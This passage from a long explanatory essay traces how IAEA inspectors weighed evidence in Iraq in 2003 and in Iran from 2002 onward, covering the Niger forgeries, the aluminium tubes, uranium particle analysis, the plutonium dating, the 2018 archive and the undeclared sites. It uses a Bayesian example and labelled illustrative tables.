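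On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic". Four days later the CIA wrote in an internal memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that it did not dispute this and that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it handed them over. A White House spokesman publicly acknowledged the forgery that July, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Officials Back Away From Prewar Iraq Nuclear Claims* (2003).

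The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) notes that exposing the forgery did not rule out the possibility that Iraq had sought uranium in some other way. An Iraqi official had visited Niger in February 1999, and Iraq suggested that this trip had started the story. The agency found no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990.

### The aluminium tubes

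The tubes were harder to judge because they were real. Between 2000 and 2002, Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes abroad. American officials believed they were for centrifuges, whose rotors can be made from such tubes. Iraq said they were for the bodies of unguided rockets.

The tubes were 81 mm in diameter, which fitted Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets. In the mid-1980s Iraq had imported 81 mm rockets with aluminium combustion chambers, fired most of them in its war with Iran, and then decided to copy them. The IAEA's written report of 27 January (IAEA, 2003) gave Iraq's account of what followed. Iraq bought 160,000 tubes in 1988 and 1989, but they had no anodised coating to protect them from corrosion, and bad storage and weather ruined most of them. Workers salvaged about 20,000 and made about 13,000 of those into rockets. When Iraq sought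 more tubes in 2000, it asked for anodised ones.

This history counts against the centrifuge theory. Iraq had a real centrifuge programme when it bought the first 160,000 tubes, and its engineers were making rotors from maraging steel and carbon fibre. Kamel told the inspectors in 1995 that the engineers preferred carbon-fibre rotors, which had reached 60,000 revolutions a minute.

The best argument for the centrifuge explanation was that Iraq had asked its suppliers for tight tolerances, meaning it would accept only small deviations from the specified dimensions. A centrifuge builder needs very tight tolerances because a rotor spinning that fast has to be almost perfectly round and balanced, but it was not obvious why a simple rocket would need tight ones. By 14 February the IAEA had confirmed that Iraq was making the rockets, but it was still asking for an explanation of the tolerances.

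Iraq answered with design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and sample tubes. The agency had brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture, and ElBaradei reported their findings on 7 March in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few of the imported rockets. An engineer who copies a part this way has no drawing to show how much variation the designer allowed, so may well demand more precision than the part needs. The copies performed badly, the project stalled, and successive committees each changed the specifications.

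The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. Much of this evidence came from Iraqi files, which Iraq could have doctored. But doctored files would have had to match the rockets, the tube samples and the interviews, and Iraq seems unlikely to have invented committee minutes that recorded years of failure. The attempted purchases were still illegal, because resolution 687 banned Iraq from importing parts for weapons of any kind.

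### What the IAEA told the Security Council

ElBaradei had told the Council on 27 January that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace". On 7 March he reported 218 inspections at 141 sites and "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival. Inspectors had entered the buildings that satellite images showed to be new or altered since 1998 and found no nuclear work in any of them. Most of the factories they visited had decayed. Fewer than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked for the company that succeeded it.

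The inspectors' survey of Iraq's rivers and canals picked up the radioisotopes that Iraqi hospitals were legally using. This showed that the survey could detect radioactive material, which gave weight to its finding nothing illicit. The inspectors also drove a radiation detector about 8,000 km around the country.

The IAEA withdrew its staff on 17 March, after a warning of imminent military action, and the invasion began three days later. The agency later wrote that it would have needed another two to three months to give the Council credible assurance.

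### What the Iraq Survey Group found

In May 2003 the United States created the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Its first chief adviser was David Kay, who had led some of the most confrontational inspections of 1991. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, succeeded him. The group interviewed scientists, visited old weapons sites and went through captured documents. It judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapon design since 1991.

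Duelfer told a US Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. His group found that Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear work had steadily declined, although it believed that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Governments therefore had reason to distrust his intentions, but they were wrong about what weapons he had. Even with the country under occupation, Duelfer could not completely rule out leftover stocks, though he thought there were none, RFE/RL reported.

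### Why a true statement looked false

Iraq later told inspectors that in July 1991 Kamel had ordered the destruction of chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related equipment. No inspectors were present, and Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the paperwork. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), one of UNSCOM's main problems was working out how much Iraq had destroyed and when.

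Kamel had told UNSCOM inspectors in August 1995, after he defected, that all the weapons had been destroyed, according to their record of the interview. When he said that nothing remained of the biological weapons, one inspector replied that the team had found no traces of their destruction. Kamel also said that Iraq had kept missile blueprints and moulds and had hidden two launchers. His testimony supported Iraq's claim to have no weapons, but it also gave governments a reason to think that Iraq was waiting to start making them again.

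The same problem came up with an explosive called HMX, which can be used in nuclear weapons. Iraq declared that it had taken 32 tonnes from a 228-tonne store that the IAEA had sealed, mixed it with sulphur, and supplied it mainly to cement plants for quarrying. Inspectors followed the paperwork and found traces of HMX where Iraq said it had stored the material. But they could not measure how much had been used in quarries, because blasting destroys the explosive.

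In 2006 the CIA reviewed its own mistakes in a paper, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained and published. PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the paper's judgement that Iraq's account had become mostly accurate by late 1995. Analysts spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, because it had lied so often and its outward behaviour looked much the same. According to OODA Loop, a Pentagon study found that American intelligence had also mistaken internal Iraqi messages about obeying the inspectors for messages about hiding weapons.

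### How much an unresolved gap proves

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows where this reasoning went wrong. An unresolved gap is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that a state hiding weapons is more likely to have one than an honest state is:

P(hiding | gap) = P(hiding) × P(gap | hiding) / [P(hiding) × P(gap | hiding) + P(honest) × P(gap | honest)]

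Here P(hiding) is the probability, before anyone looks at the gap, that the state is hiding weapons, and P(gap | hiding) is the probability of a gap if it is. The following numbers are all invented. Suppose P(hiding) is 30 per cent and 95 per cent of states hiding weapons would have a gap. If honest states usually kept good records, perhaps only 10 per cent of them would have one. But among honest states that had burned their files and destroyed their weapons without witnesses, the figure might be 80 per cent.

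| Probability of hidden weapons before the gap | After the gap, if 10% of honest states have one | After the gap, if 80% of honest states have one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 34% |
| 70% | 96% | 73% |

The gap would be strong evidence if the records were good, but with records like Iraq's it raises the probability by only three or four percentage points. Someone who was already 70 per cent sure would remain fairly sure, but their confidence would be based on Iraq's earlier lies rather than on the gap.

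A long list of gaps can also mislead. If ten gaps were independent, each with the odds in the last column, together they would raise a probability of 30 per cent to about 71 per cent. But if one decision to burn the files caused all ten, they provide little more evidence than a single gap.

Inspections that find nothing should lower the probability that a programme exists. If inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of finding an existing programme and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would cut the 34 per cent to 13 per cent and the 73 per cent to 45 per cent. A government could avoid this conclusion by assuming that Iraq hid things so well that inspectors had almost no chance of finding them, but then no inspection could have changed its mind.

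### The burden of proof

Powell answered that the inspectors did not have to prove anything. The Council had ordered Iraq to disarm and to show that it had done so, and Iraq had created the uncertainty itself by destroying weapons in secret. If inspectors accepted "we destroyed it, but we have no records" from Iraq, any government could hide weapons and say the same.

Iraq could also have done more. In the meeting record published by the United Nations (2003), Blix said that a country with such a developed administration should have been able to find more documents. Iraq had recently named many of the people who took part in the 1991 destruction, and Blix reasoned that if their names survived, records of the quantities should too. In January inspectors found 2,000 pages, mostly on lasers and laser enrichment, in a scientist's home. The pages did not change the IAEA's conclusions, but Iraq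 should have handed them over long before.

These are good reasons for keeping sanctions and inspectors in place while doubts remain. But a burden of proof only determines who bears the consequences when the evidence is inconclusive. It does not make hidden weapons more likely to exist. Powell conflated the burden of proof with the likelihood that weapons existed when he said of Iraq's weapons, "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise."

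The IAEA had planned for the possibility that some questions would never be answered. After giving the Council its assurance, it intended to keep using cameras, air samplers and unannounced inspections in Iraq indefinitely, so that it could detect any attempt to restart the programme even if the files from 1991 were never found.

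## Iran, 2002 to 2015: particles, dates and a changing account

While inspectors were waiting to return to Iraq, the IAEA was starting to ask questions about its neighbour. Iran had had a safeguards agreement since 1974. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference that the government was secretly building nuclear plants. Some of its information later proved accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). In September ElBaradei asked Iran whether it was building a large underground plant at Natanz, and Iran agreed to a visit. This was planned for October but did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the June 2003 report that began a long series under this title. (The November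 report gives 20 and 21 February.)

At Natanz, ElBaradei saw a pilot enrichment plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and an unfinished plant for more than 50,000. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235.

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach. Under rules dating from 1976, Iran had to supply the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. But Iran said its engineers had developed the centrifuges in about five years from published papers and computer simulations, without using any nuclear material. If they had tested a centrifuge with UF6, Iran should have declared both the gas and the location of the test.

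### The missing gas

During the February visit Iran admitted that it had imported 1,800 kg of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the IAEA. The supplier had only recently confirmed the sale, after repeated enquiries. Iran said it had thought the quantity too small to report, but the limit it cited only exempted small imports from advance notice.

The shipment included 1,000 kg of UF6 in one large cylinder and two small ones. When inspectors checked the cylinders in March, they found that 1.9 kg was missing from the small ones. Iran blamed leaking valves and later added that the storeroom could reach 55°C in summer.

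The missing gas contained only about 9 grams of uranium-235, a tiny fraction of the 75 kg significant quantity. But it was enough to test centrifuges, and in October 2003 Iran admitted that it had used the gas for this. Yet the storeroom samples did contain traces of UF6, as if there had been a leak. Iran then suggested that these traces came from other bottles of UF6 made in Iran. The IAEA did not find this technically plausible either, but said in November 2004 that it could pursue the matter only if new information appeared.

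Iran had concealed other experiments by declaring the uranium lost. In 1998 it had reported that 13.1 kg of a 50 kg batch of depleted uranium dioxide had gone missing during fuel research. In July 2003, samples of laboratory waste contained depleted uranium tetrafluoride, a compound Iran said it had never tried to make. Iran then admitted that its chemists had made it from some of the "lost" uranium. They had also put about 6.9 kg of this uranium in a research reactor to produce plutonium, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report.

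### The workshop at Kalaye Electric

In February 2003 the IAEA also asked about press reports of enrichment at the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran firm owned by Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran said that the company's workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. It refused to let inspectors visit or take samples, arguing that only the Additional Protocol, which it had not signed, could require it to. The IAEA accepted that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, and appealed for access on the basis of Iran's stated policy of transparency.

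Iran granted access in stages. In March officials showed inspectors part of the site but kept them out of one building, saying it was a store and they had no keys. In May inspectors saw the whole workshop but took no samples. They took swipe samples between 9 and 12 August, and noticed considerable changes to the premises since March. Iranian officials told them that the store was becoming a laboratory, according to the IAEA's August 2003 report.

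The swipes still picked up particles of low and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stocks. But because of the renovation, inspectors had lost the chance to see the equipment in place or sample the building while it was there, which made it harder to work out where the particles came from. In its November 2004 review of the whole investigation, the IAEA called the renovation part of an attempt to conceal the work.

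In early October, Iranian officials said they had scrapped all of the workshop's centrifuges. At the end of the month, they presented the machines to inspectors at Natanz. Iran had been hiding them at Pars Trash, another company in Tehran.

Inspectors also had reasons besides the particles to doubt Iran's account. In June a team of centrifuge experts recognised the machines at Natanz as an early European design. They judged that nobody could have developed the machines to that level from published papers and simulations without testing them with UF6. In August Iran changed its account, saying it had decided in 1985, not 1997, to develop centrifuges and had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. It still denied any tests with UF6.

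Iran changed its story partly because of particles from Natanz. Inspectors had taken swipes in the pilot plant before any uranium entered it on 25 June, to get a baseline for later samples. On 11 June they told Iran that some of these swipes contained highly enriched uranium. Iran replied in August that the particles must have arrived on imported centrifuge parts, so it had to abandon its claim that the programme was entirely home-grown.

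### The October 2003 declaration

On 12 September 2003 the Board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures and declare all the equipment it had imported for enrichment. Hassan Rohani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, promised ElBaradei a full disclosure, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation sent it in a letter dated 21 October.

Iran now admitted to testing centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye Electric in 1999 and 2002, and said it had enriched uranium to 1.2 per cent. It also admitted to laser enrichment experiments, for which it had imported 50 kg of uranium metal without reporting it. It further admitted to many undeclared experiments in uranium chemistry and to separating a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA reported in November that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement over many years, but that the agency had so far found no evidence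 that this work was part of a weapons programme.

Iran described the letter as covering "the full scope of Iranian nuclear activities" and as a "complete centrifuge R&D chronology". In December inspectors found two mass spectrometers that Iran had used to measure uranium from the laser experiments and had left out of the declaration. In January they learned of a more serious omission.

Iran had declared only one type of centrifuge, the P-1. It had left out the P-2, a more advanced design with rotors made of maraging steel, which Iraq had also bought. Iran had bought its technology from the same black-market network as Libya, which had just opened its own secret programme to inspectors. The network's best-known member was the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Iran Nuclear Plan Discovered*, inspectors found the omission by comparing what the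 network had sold to Libya with what Iran said it had received.

The IAEA asked Iran about the P-2 in early January 2004. On 20 January Iran admitted that it had received P-2 drawings in 1994 and had tested some rotors without nuclear material. Officials first said they had left this out because they were short of time. In February they argued that Iran had to report such work only under the Additional Protocol. Rohani told reporters much the same, according to IRNA's *Iran Says it was Not Necessary to Give Full Report to IAEA* (2004).

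Iran's legal argument had some merit, because these tests had involved no uranium. But Iran had offered a complete history of its centrifuge research and described the P-1 in detail. It had also moved the P-2 equipment to Pars Trash, where it was hiding the P-1 machines, as the IAEA pointed out in its February 2004 report. It is hard to believe that officials who had recently hidden both sets of equipment forgot the P-2.

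Iran's account of the P-2 also kept changing. It first said that a private company had made all the components in its own workshop. By the end of May 2004 it had admitted importing some magnets and making the rotors on a site belonging to the Defence Industries Organization, according to the IAEA's June 2004 report. The company's owner had asked a European dealer about 4,000 magnets and hinted at larger orders. A diplomat told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that each centrifuge needed two. At that rate, 4,000 magnets would be enough for 2,000 machines, but the owner said he had made only seven rotors and had mentioned larger orders to get a good price.

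The IAEA also doubted Iran's claim that it had received the drawings in the mid-1990s but done no work on them until 2002. The owner said he first saw them early that year, yet he was soon building a rotor to a modified design. Iran blamed the delay on a shortage of specialists and changes of management. The agency replied that this explanation did not give enough assurance that no work had taken place in between.

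### The age of the plutonium

Iran had made its plutonium by irradiating 7 kg of depleted uranium dioxide in the Tehran Research Reactor and then processing 3 kg of it. In November 2003 Iran said the experiments took place between 1988 and 1992, but it later gave the final year as 1993.

Inspectors first questioned how much plutonium Iran had produced, and later when it had produced it. Iran estimated the amount at about 200 micrograms. The IAEA calculated about 100 milligrams, 500 times as much, from the weight of the uranium and its time in the reactor. Iran accepted the agency's figure in May 2004 after correcting its own data and equation, although its officials maintained that they had ended up with only 200 micrograms because of poor chemistry. Even 100 milligrams is only 1/80,000 of a significant quantity.

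In November 2003 Iran presented the separated plutonium in two small bottles of solution, one of which had leaked into its outer container. By the dates Iran gave, the plutonium was 12 to 16 years old. Laboratories dated it by its decay products, as they had North Korea's, and the results suggested it was younger. Iran repeated that it had separated no plutonium since 1993. The agency took new samples in September 2004 and got the same result.

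Inspectors had also found unexpected americium-241 in samples from a glove box. Iran said that its scientists had used the box in the early 1980s for work on smoke detectors, which contain americium. This was a reasonable explanation for the americium, but it did not explain why the solution looked too young, because stray americium makes plutonium look older.

In April 2005 Iran told inspectors that its scientists had purified the solution from one bottle in 1995 and from the other in 1998, and had made a small plutonium disk from each for radiation measurements. Purification resets plutonium's measured age, so plutonium that Iran had separated by 1993 would have looked about nine years old in September 2004 if purified in 1995, and about six if purified in 1998.

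In a letter that June, Iran insisted that the research project had ended in 1993, because it had not irradiated any more uranium to make plutonium after that, and it regarded the later purification as separate work. The distinction is real, and it means that Iran added two later dates to its account without changing when the project ended. But Iran had promised a full account in October 2003, and it mentioned this work only after sample results had twice contradicted its earlier statements. In North Korea, a second purification had been only a possible explanation for the latest date. Iran gave this as its own explanation, and in August 2007 the IAEA accepted that Iran's statements about the plutonium were consistent with the agency's findings.

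### The imported parts

Iran was largely right that the highly enriched particles came from imported parts. Inspectors could not take its word for this, since it had a strong motive to blame somebody else. Secretly enriching uranium far beyond the 1.2 per cent Iran admitted would also have left such particles. To choose between the explanations, the IAEA needed to know which parts Iran had imported and where it had kept them. It also needed samples from the places the parts had passed through before reaching Iran.

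Iran supplied a list of imported and home-made parts in October 2003. By November 2004 the agency had taken about 300 samples from workshops, stores and individual parts. Some results fitted Iran's explanation better than others.

| Uranium found | Where inspectors found it | How well it fitted the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched, about 54 per cent | Many particles on imported parts and on rotors assembled from them, and some at Kalaye Electric | Well |
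| Highly enriched, about 36 per cent | Mainly one room at Kalaye Electric and balancing machines moved from there, with only negligible traces on imported parts | Badly |
| Mostly low enriched | Parts made in Iran | Unclear, though shared testing equipment might have contaminated them |
| Enriched up to about 70 per cent, with almost no depleted uranium | Imported parts and Kalaye Electric | Fairly well |

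The lack of depleted uranium matters because enrichment always produces it. A workshop that had enriched uranium to 70 per cent would have handled far more depleted uranium than enriched uranium, and some of the depleted uranium should have shown up on the swipes. Imported parts could have picked up dust without depleted uranium in a section of a foreign plant that handled only enriched uranium.

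Many of the particles also contained unusually large amounts of uranium-236. This isotope forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting, and natural uranium contains almost none. The particles therefore probably came from enriching uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, but Iran had declared that it tested its centrifuges with natural UF6. The country that supplied most of the parts gave the IAEA some of its own results, which also showed high, though different, levels of uranium-236.

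The agency wanted to check these results itself. It took samples in a third country, at places where the network had stored the parts in the mid-1990s. In May 2005 the supplier country sent centrifuge parts for the agency's laboratory to analyse. The IAEA's reports do not name this country, but Dawn reported that it was Pakistan. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* also credited progress on the particles to "the active cooperation of Pakistan". Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the agency could not demand this help.

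The laboratory finished its analysis in early August. The IAEA's September 2005 report concluded that the results "tend, on balance, to support Iran's statement" that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from abroad. If Iran had enriched the uranium itself, the isotopes would have resembled those on the Pakistani parts only by a remarkable coincidence.

After the comparison, the agency still could not explain all of the low-enriched particles, and Iran's own tests might have produced some of them. In June 2004 the agency had also thought it unlikely that it could trace the 36 per cent particles to this supplier. Uranium of that enrichment is typical of fuel for certain research reactors outside Iran. Even so, the most alarming particles at Kalaye Electric, where Iran was hiding centrifuge tests, had mostly come from elsewhere. Anyone who had treated the particles in 2003 as proof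 that Iran was making bomb-grade uranium would probably have been wrong.

### Non-compliance and the work plan

On 24 September 2005, three weeks after this report, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It based the finding on breaches that the IAEA had listed in November 2003 and Iran had already admitted, such as the unreported imports, centrifuge tests and plutonium experiments. So it did not need to decide who had made the highly enriched uranium.

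The Board had waited almost two years while Iran suspended its enrichment work and negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant at Esfahan that converts uranium ore concentrate into UF6. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council then passed six resolutions, several of which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran ignored most of these demands.

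In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan for resolving the remaining questions. Most were resolved, according to the Congressional Research Service, but in June 2008 ElBaradei told the Board that "one remaining major issue" was whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Governments had given the IAEA documents that pointed to such work. Iran said that it had never worked on nuclear weapons and that some of the evidence was not authentic. It also objected that answering the agency's questions would reveal secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. The agency suggested several ways to protect those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information.

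Inspectors had much weaker powers in Iran than in Iraq. ElBaradei warned the Board in 2004 that the agency had limited legal authority to investigate weapons work unless it involved nuclear material. Iran voluntarily let inspectors into some military sites. In January 2005 it allowed them to choose one of four areas at Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran, and visit five buildings there. They found no nuclear material or suspicious equipment, and asked to see another area.

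### The 2011 annex

In November 2011 the IAEA set out its evidence in an annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011). The agency had information from more than ten governments, which it compared with what it had learned from Iran, from the supply network and from its own inquiries. It judged the information credible overall. It concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had a structured programme of work relevant to a nuclear explosive, including detonators, high explosives and computer models, and that some of this work might have continued afterwards.

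Most of the work described in the annex would have left no uranium for swipes to detect, as they had at Kalaye Electric, so the agency had to judge whether documents from different sources agreed. After the forged Niger letters, it could not take documents from governments on trust. The annex drew on many more sources than those letters, but Iran could still dispute individual documents.

Iranian and IAEA officials met ten times between January 2012 and May 2013 without settling the matter. In November 2013 they agreed on a new framework for cooperation, and over the next two years Iran answered some of the agency's questions, including some about high explosives.

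### What the Board closed in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which restricted its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran and the IAEA also agreed on a road map for finishing the inquiry into weapons work by the end of the year. Iran had to give explanations and access on schedule, but it did not have to admit to anything.

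In its final assessment, issued on 2 December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to study matters relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible signs that such work took place after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

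That September, inspectors had finally seen the building at Parchin that interested them most, after satellites had photographed years of alterations to it. Iran said it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives. The agency concluded that its samples and the satellite images did not support this account, and that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

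On 15 December the Board adopted a resolution that noted Iran's cooperation with the road map and stated "that this closes the Board's consideration" of the outstanding issues. The Board took the inquiry into Iran's past off its agenda and turned to monitoring the JCPOA. The final assessment had contradicted Iran's denial that it had ever worked on a weapon, and the Board did not accept that denial. It also did not find that Iran's declarations were complete or make a new finding of non-compliance over the weapons work. The IAEA had not concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

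The resolution asked the Director General to report at any time if there were reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement. Such grounds emerged after Israel seized an archive of Iranian weapons documents in 2018.

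## Iran, 2018 to 2026: the archive, four undeclared locations and the loss of access

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took a large part of the records of Iran's old nuclear weapons project. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced the theft on 30 April. He said they had taken 55,000 pages on paper and the equivalent of another 55,000 in computer files on 183 discs. The IAEA's Board had taken Iran's past weapons work off its agenda little more than two years earlier.

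The papers describe the Amad Plan, a project that formally ended in 2003. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the papers cover about 15 major sites besides the four that the IAEA later investigated. One was Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran placed under safeguards only after its existence became public in 2009. In the archive it was code-named al Ghadir, and its purpose was to make weapon-grade uranium from low-enriched uranium supplied by Natanz. The analysis also states that the IAEA holds the whole archive.

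### Testing a stolen archive

The IAEA had good reason to be careful with these papers. Israel, which had stolen them, could choose which pages inspectors saw, and it openly wanted other governments to take a harder line on Iran. Iran says the documents are forgeries.

But the documents also made claims about particular buildings, dates and equipment, and the IAEA could check these against evidence that Israel did not control. Commercial satellites had photographed the sites for years before the theft. Iran's own accounts recorded how much uranium its laboratories had handled. Inspectors could also visit the places and take swipes, because Iran had been provisionally applying the Additional Protocol since January 2016. (It stopped in February 2021, and inspectors have had no complementary access since.)

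In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. Its questions eventually covered four places, three of which inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. At all three, they found man-made uranium particles, meaning uranium that somebody had processed, according to the IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The evidence is much stronger for some of the four places than for others.

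### Turquzabad

In September 2018 Netanyahu told the United Nations General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear material and equipment at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The site was an open-air store for cargo containers and scrap. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA's satellite images showed containers moving in and out between 2010 and 2018. From early November, a few weeks after the speech, the images showed the ground being scraped and landscaped.

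Samples that inspectors took there in February 2019 contained particles of natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium with detectable uranium-236. The agency concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It thinks that workers dismantled some containers on the spot and moved others away intact in 2018, but it does not know where those went.

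Iran said that there had never been any nuclear activity or storage at Turquzabad. It described an ordinary industrial area where firms kept detergents, food, tyres and scrap, and said that a tenant had levelled the ground at the landlord's request before handing back the property. In August 2023 Iran added that workers had dismantled all the containers on site, and promised to supply evidence of this and to say where the pieces were. Inspectors could then have taken swipe samples from the scrap, which would have been an easy way for Iran to support its account, but by February 2025 it had supplied neither the evidence nor the location.

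### Varamin

The IAEA believes that Iran ran a small undeclared plant at Varamin, near Tehran, from 1999 to 2003. The plant milled uranium ore and converted it into oxide, and on a laboratory scale into uranium tetrafluoride and UF6, the gas that centrifuges need. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but inspectors who took samples there in August 2020 still found uranium particles of the kind that conversion work would leave.

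Albright and colleagues describe a detailed account of how Iran closed the plant. In late 2003 and 2004, workers sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and whether it was "essential", then packed it into 13 containers, five of them essential. The load included small UF6 cylinders. The IAEA thinks containers from Varamin eventually reached Turquzabad and says the samples support this.

Iran says Varamin extracted sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until the business became unprofitable in 2004. Inspectors found no trace of the salt. Iran replied that this does not prove the salt was never there, which is fair, because sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and 16 years had passed. Iran also objected that the agency had linked the containers to Turquzabad through a single poor-quality satellite image. But a salt works would not leave processed uranium behind, so Iran still had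 to explain the particles.

### Why Varamin cannot explain all the particles

Varamin could have supplied the natural uranium found at Turquzabad but not the other particles. The IAEA states this without giving its reasoning, but milling and conversion are chemical processes, which leave isotope ratios practically unchanged. Every particle from a plant that processed ore should therefore have about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and almost no uranium-236.

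Low-enriched particles contain more uranium-235 than the 0.7 per cent in natural uranium, so they must have come from enrichment. Slightly depleted particles contain less, and could be leftovers from enrichment or uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. Mixing natural and enriched uranium at Varamin could not have produced the depleted particles, because such a blend always contains at least 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The low-enriched particles also contained uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so at least some of their uranium had been through one.

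So something other than the Varamin equipment had also been at Turquzabad. It may have been contaminated centrifuge parts, since many particles on the parts Iran imported in the 1990s also contained uranium-236. That would suggest Iran was storing undeclared equipment there rather than enriching uranium. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says the agency has also matched some Turquzabad particles to ones from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, but disputes the match. It also mentions uranium enriched to as much as 18 per cent, and says neither Iran nor the agency can explain where it came from.

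### Marivan

Marivan is the IAEA's name for a site near Abadeh, in central Iran, with an outdoor area for testing explosives and support buildings. The agency believes Iran carried out several explosive tests there in 2003. According to Albright and colleagues, four of them used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, the half-spheres of explosive that would squeeze the core of a bomb. Iran was also preparing for a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapon-grade core and use detectors to see whether it releases neutrons at the right moment. The agency has no information on whether Iran carried out that test.

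Iran started to demolish the support buildings after the agency first asked to visit in 2019. Inspectors reached the site in August 2020 and found particles of depleted uranium, but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later also demolished. Iran blamed scrap-metal scavengers for the ruined buildings. It said the bunker belonged to a depot in a disused mine where workers blew up old munitions.

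Disposing of munitions would explain the explosions, but it doesn't require neutron detectors. The evidence for the detectors is largely photographs from what Iran calls its "arch enemy", and Iran disputes that they are genuine. In 2023 Iran also offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium, and the IAEA stopped treating the site as an outstanding issue. The IAEA's finding about the explosive tests therefore depends much more on documents than its findings about Varamin and Turquzabad do.

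### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, had been a headquarters of the weapons project until Iran levelled it in late 2003 and early 2004. Inspectors visited in June 2004, after Albright's institute published satellite images of the clearance, but Iran would not let them see the rubble it had hauled away. The IAEA calls such clearing "sanitization". Iran says the city needed the land for a road and that it supplied the legal papers to prove it. In 2021 the agency decided another visit would be pointless.

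Although the IAEA has no incriminating sample from this site, it concluded that in 2003 scientists there drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to produce flakes, and treated the flakes chemically at least twice. Albright and colleagues explain that the purpose was to make a neutron source. Uranium combined with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, can release neutrons when a shock wave hits it at the centre of a bomb. Iraq had been working on a polonium-beryllium device for the same purpose.

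The IAEA told Iran in January 2022 that it no longer regarded the Lavisan-Shian issue as outstanding, because it had concluded that more work was unlikely to achieve anything with the site destroyed and no information from Iran. It had not accepted Iran's account. It did, however, trace the metal for the disc to the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory.

### The laboratory's uranium balance

Between 1995 and 2000 the laboratory made uranium metal in experiments that Iran did not declare at the time. Iran reported the leftover material in 2003 and 2004, including an estimate of how much uranium was in the solid waste, and the IAEA put the material under seal.

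In March 2022 Iran dissolved the waste and some metal items at its conversion plant in Isfahan (spelled Esfahan in older reports) and declared 302.7 kg of natural uranium. Solid waste is hard to measure because the uranium is unevenly spread through it, but once it is dissolved, inspectors can calculate the total from the volume of the solution and a few small samples. The amount they verified did not match the amount declared.

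In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounts, which lowered the figure for the uranium in the waste. This resolved the discrepancy at Isfahan, but the laboratory's accounts also included the waste, so the correction created a discrepancy there. The following invented figures show how this works.

| | Before the correction (kg) | After the correction (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium used in the experiments | 100 | 100 |
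| Uranium recovered as metal | 60 | 60 |
| Uranium declared in the waste | 40 | 30 |
| **Unaccounted for at the laboratory** | 0 | 10 |
| Uranium measured when the waste was dissolved | 30 | 30 |
| **Unaccounted for at Isfahan** | 10 | 0 |

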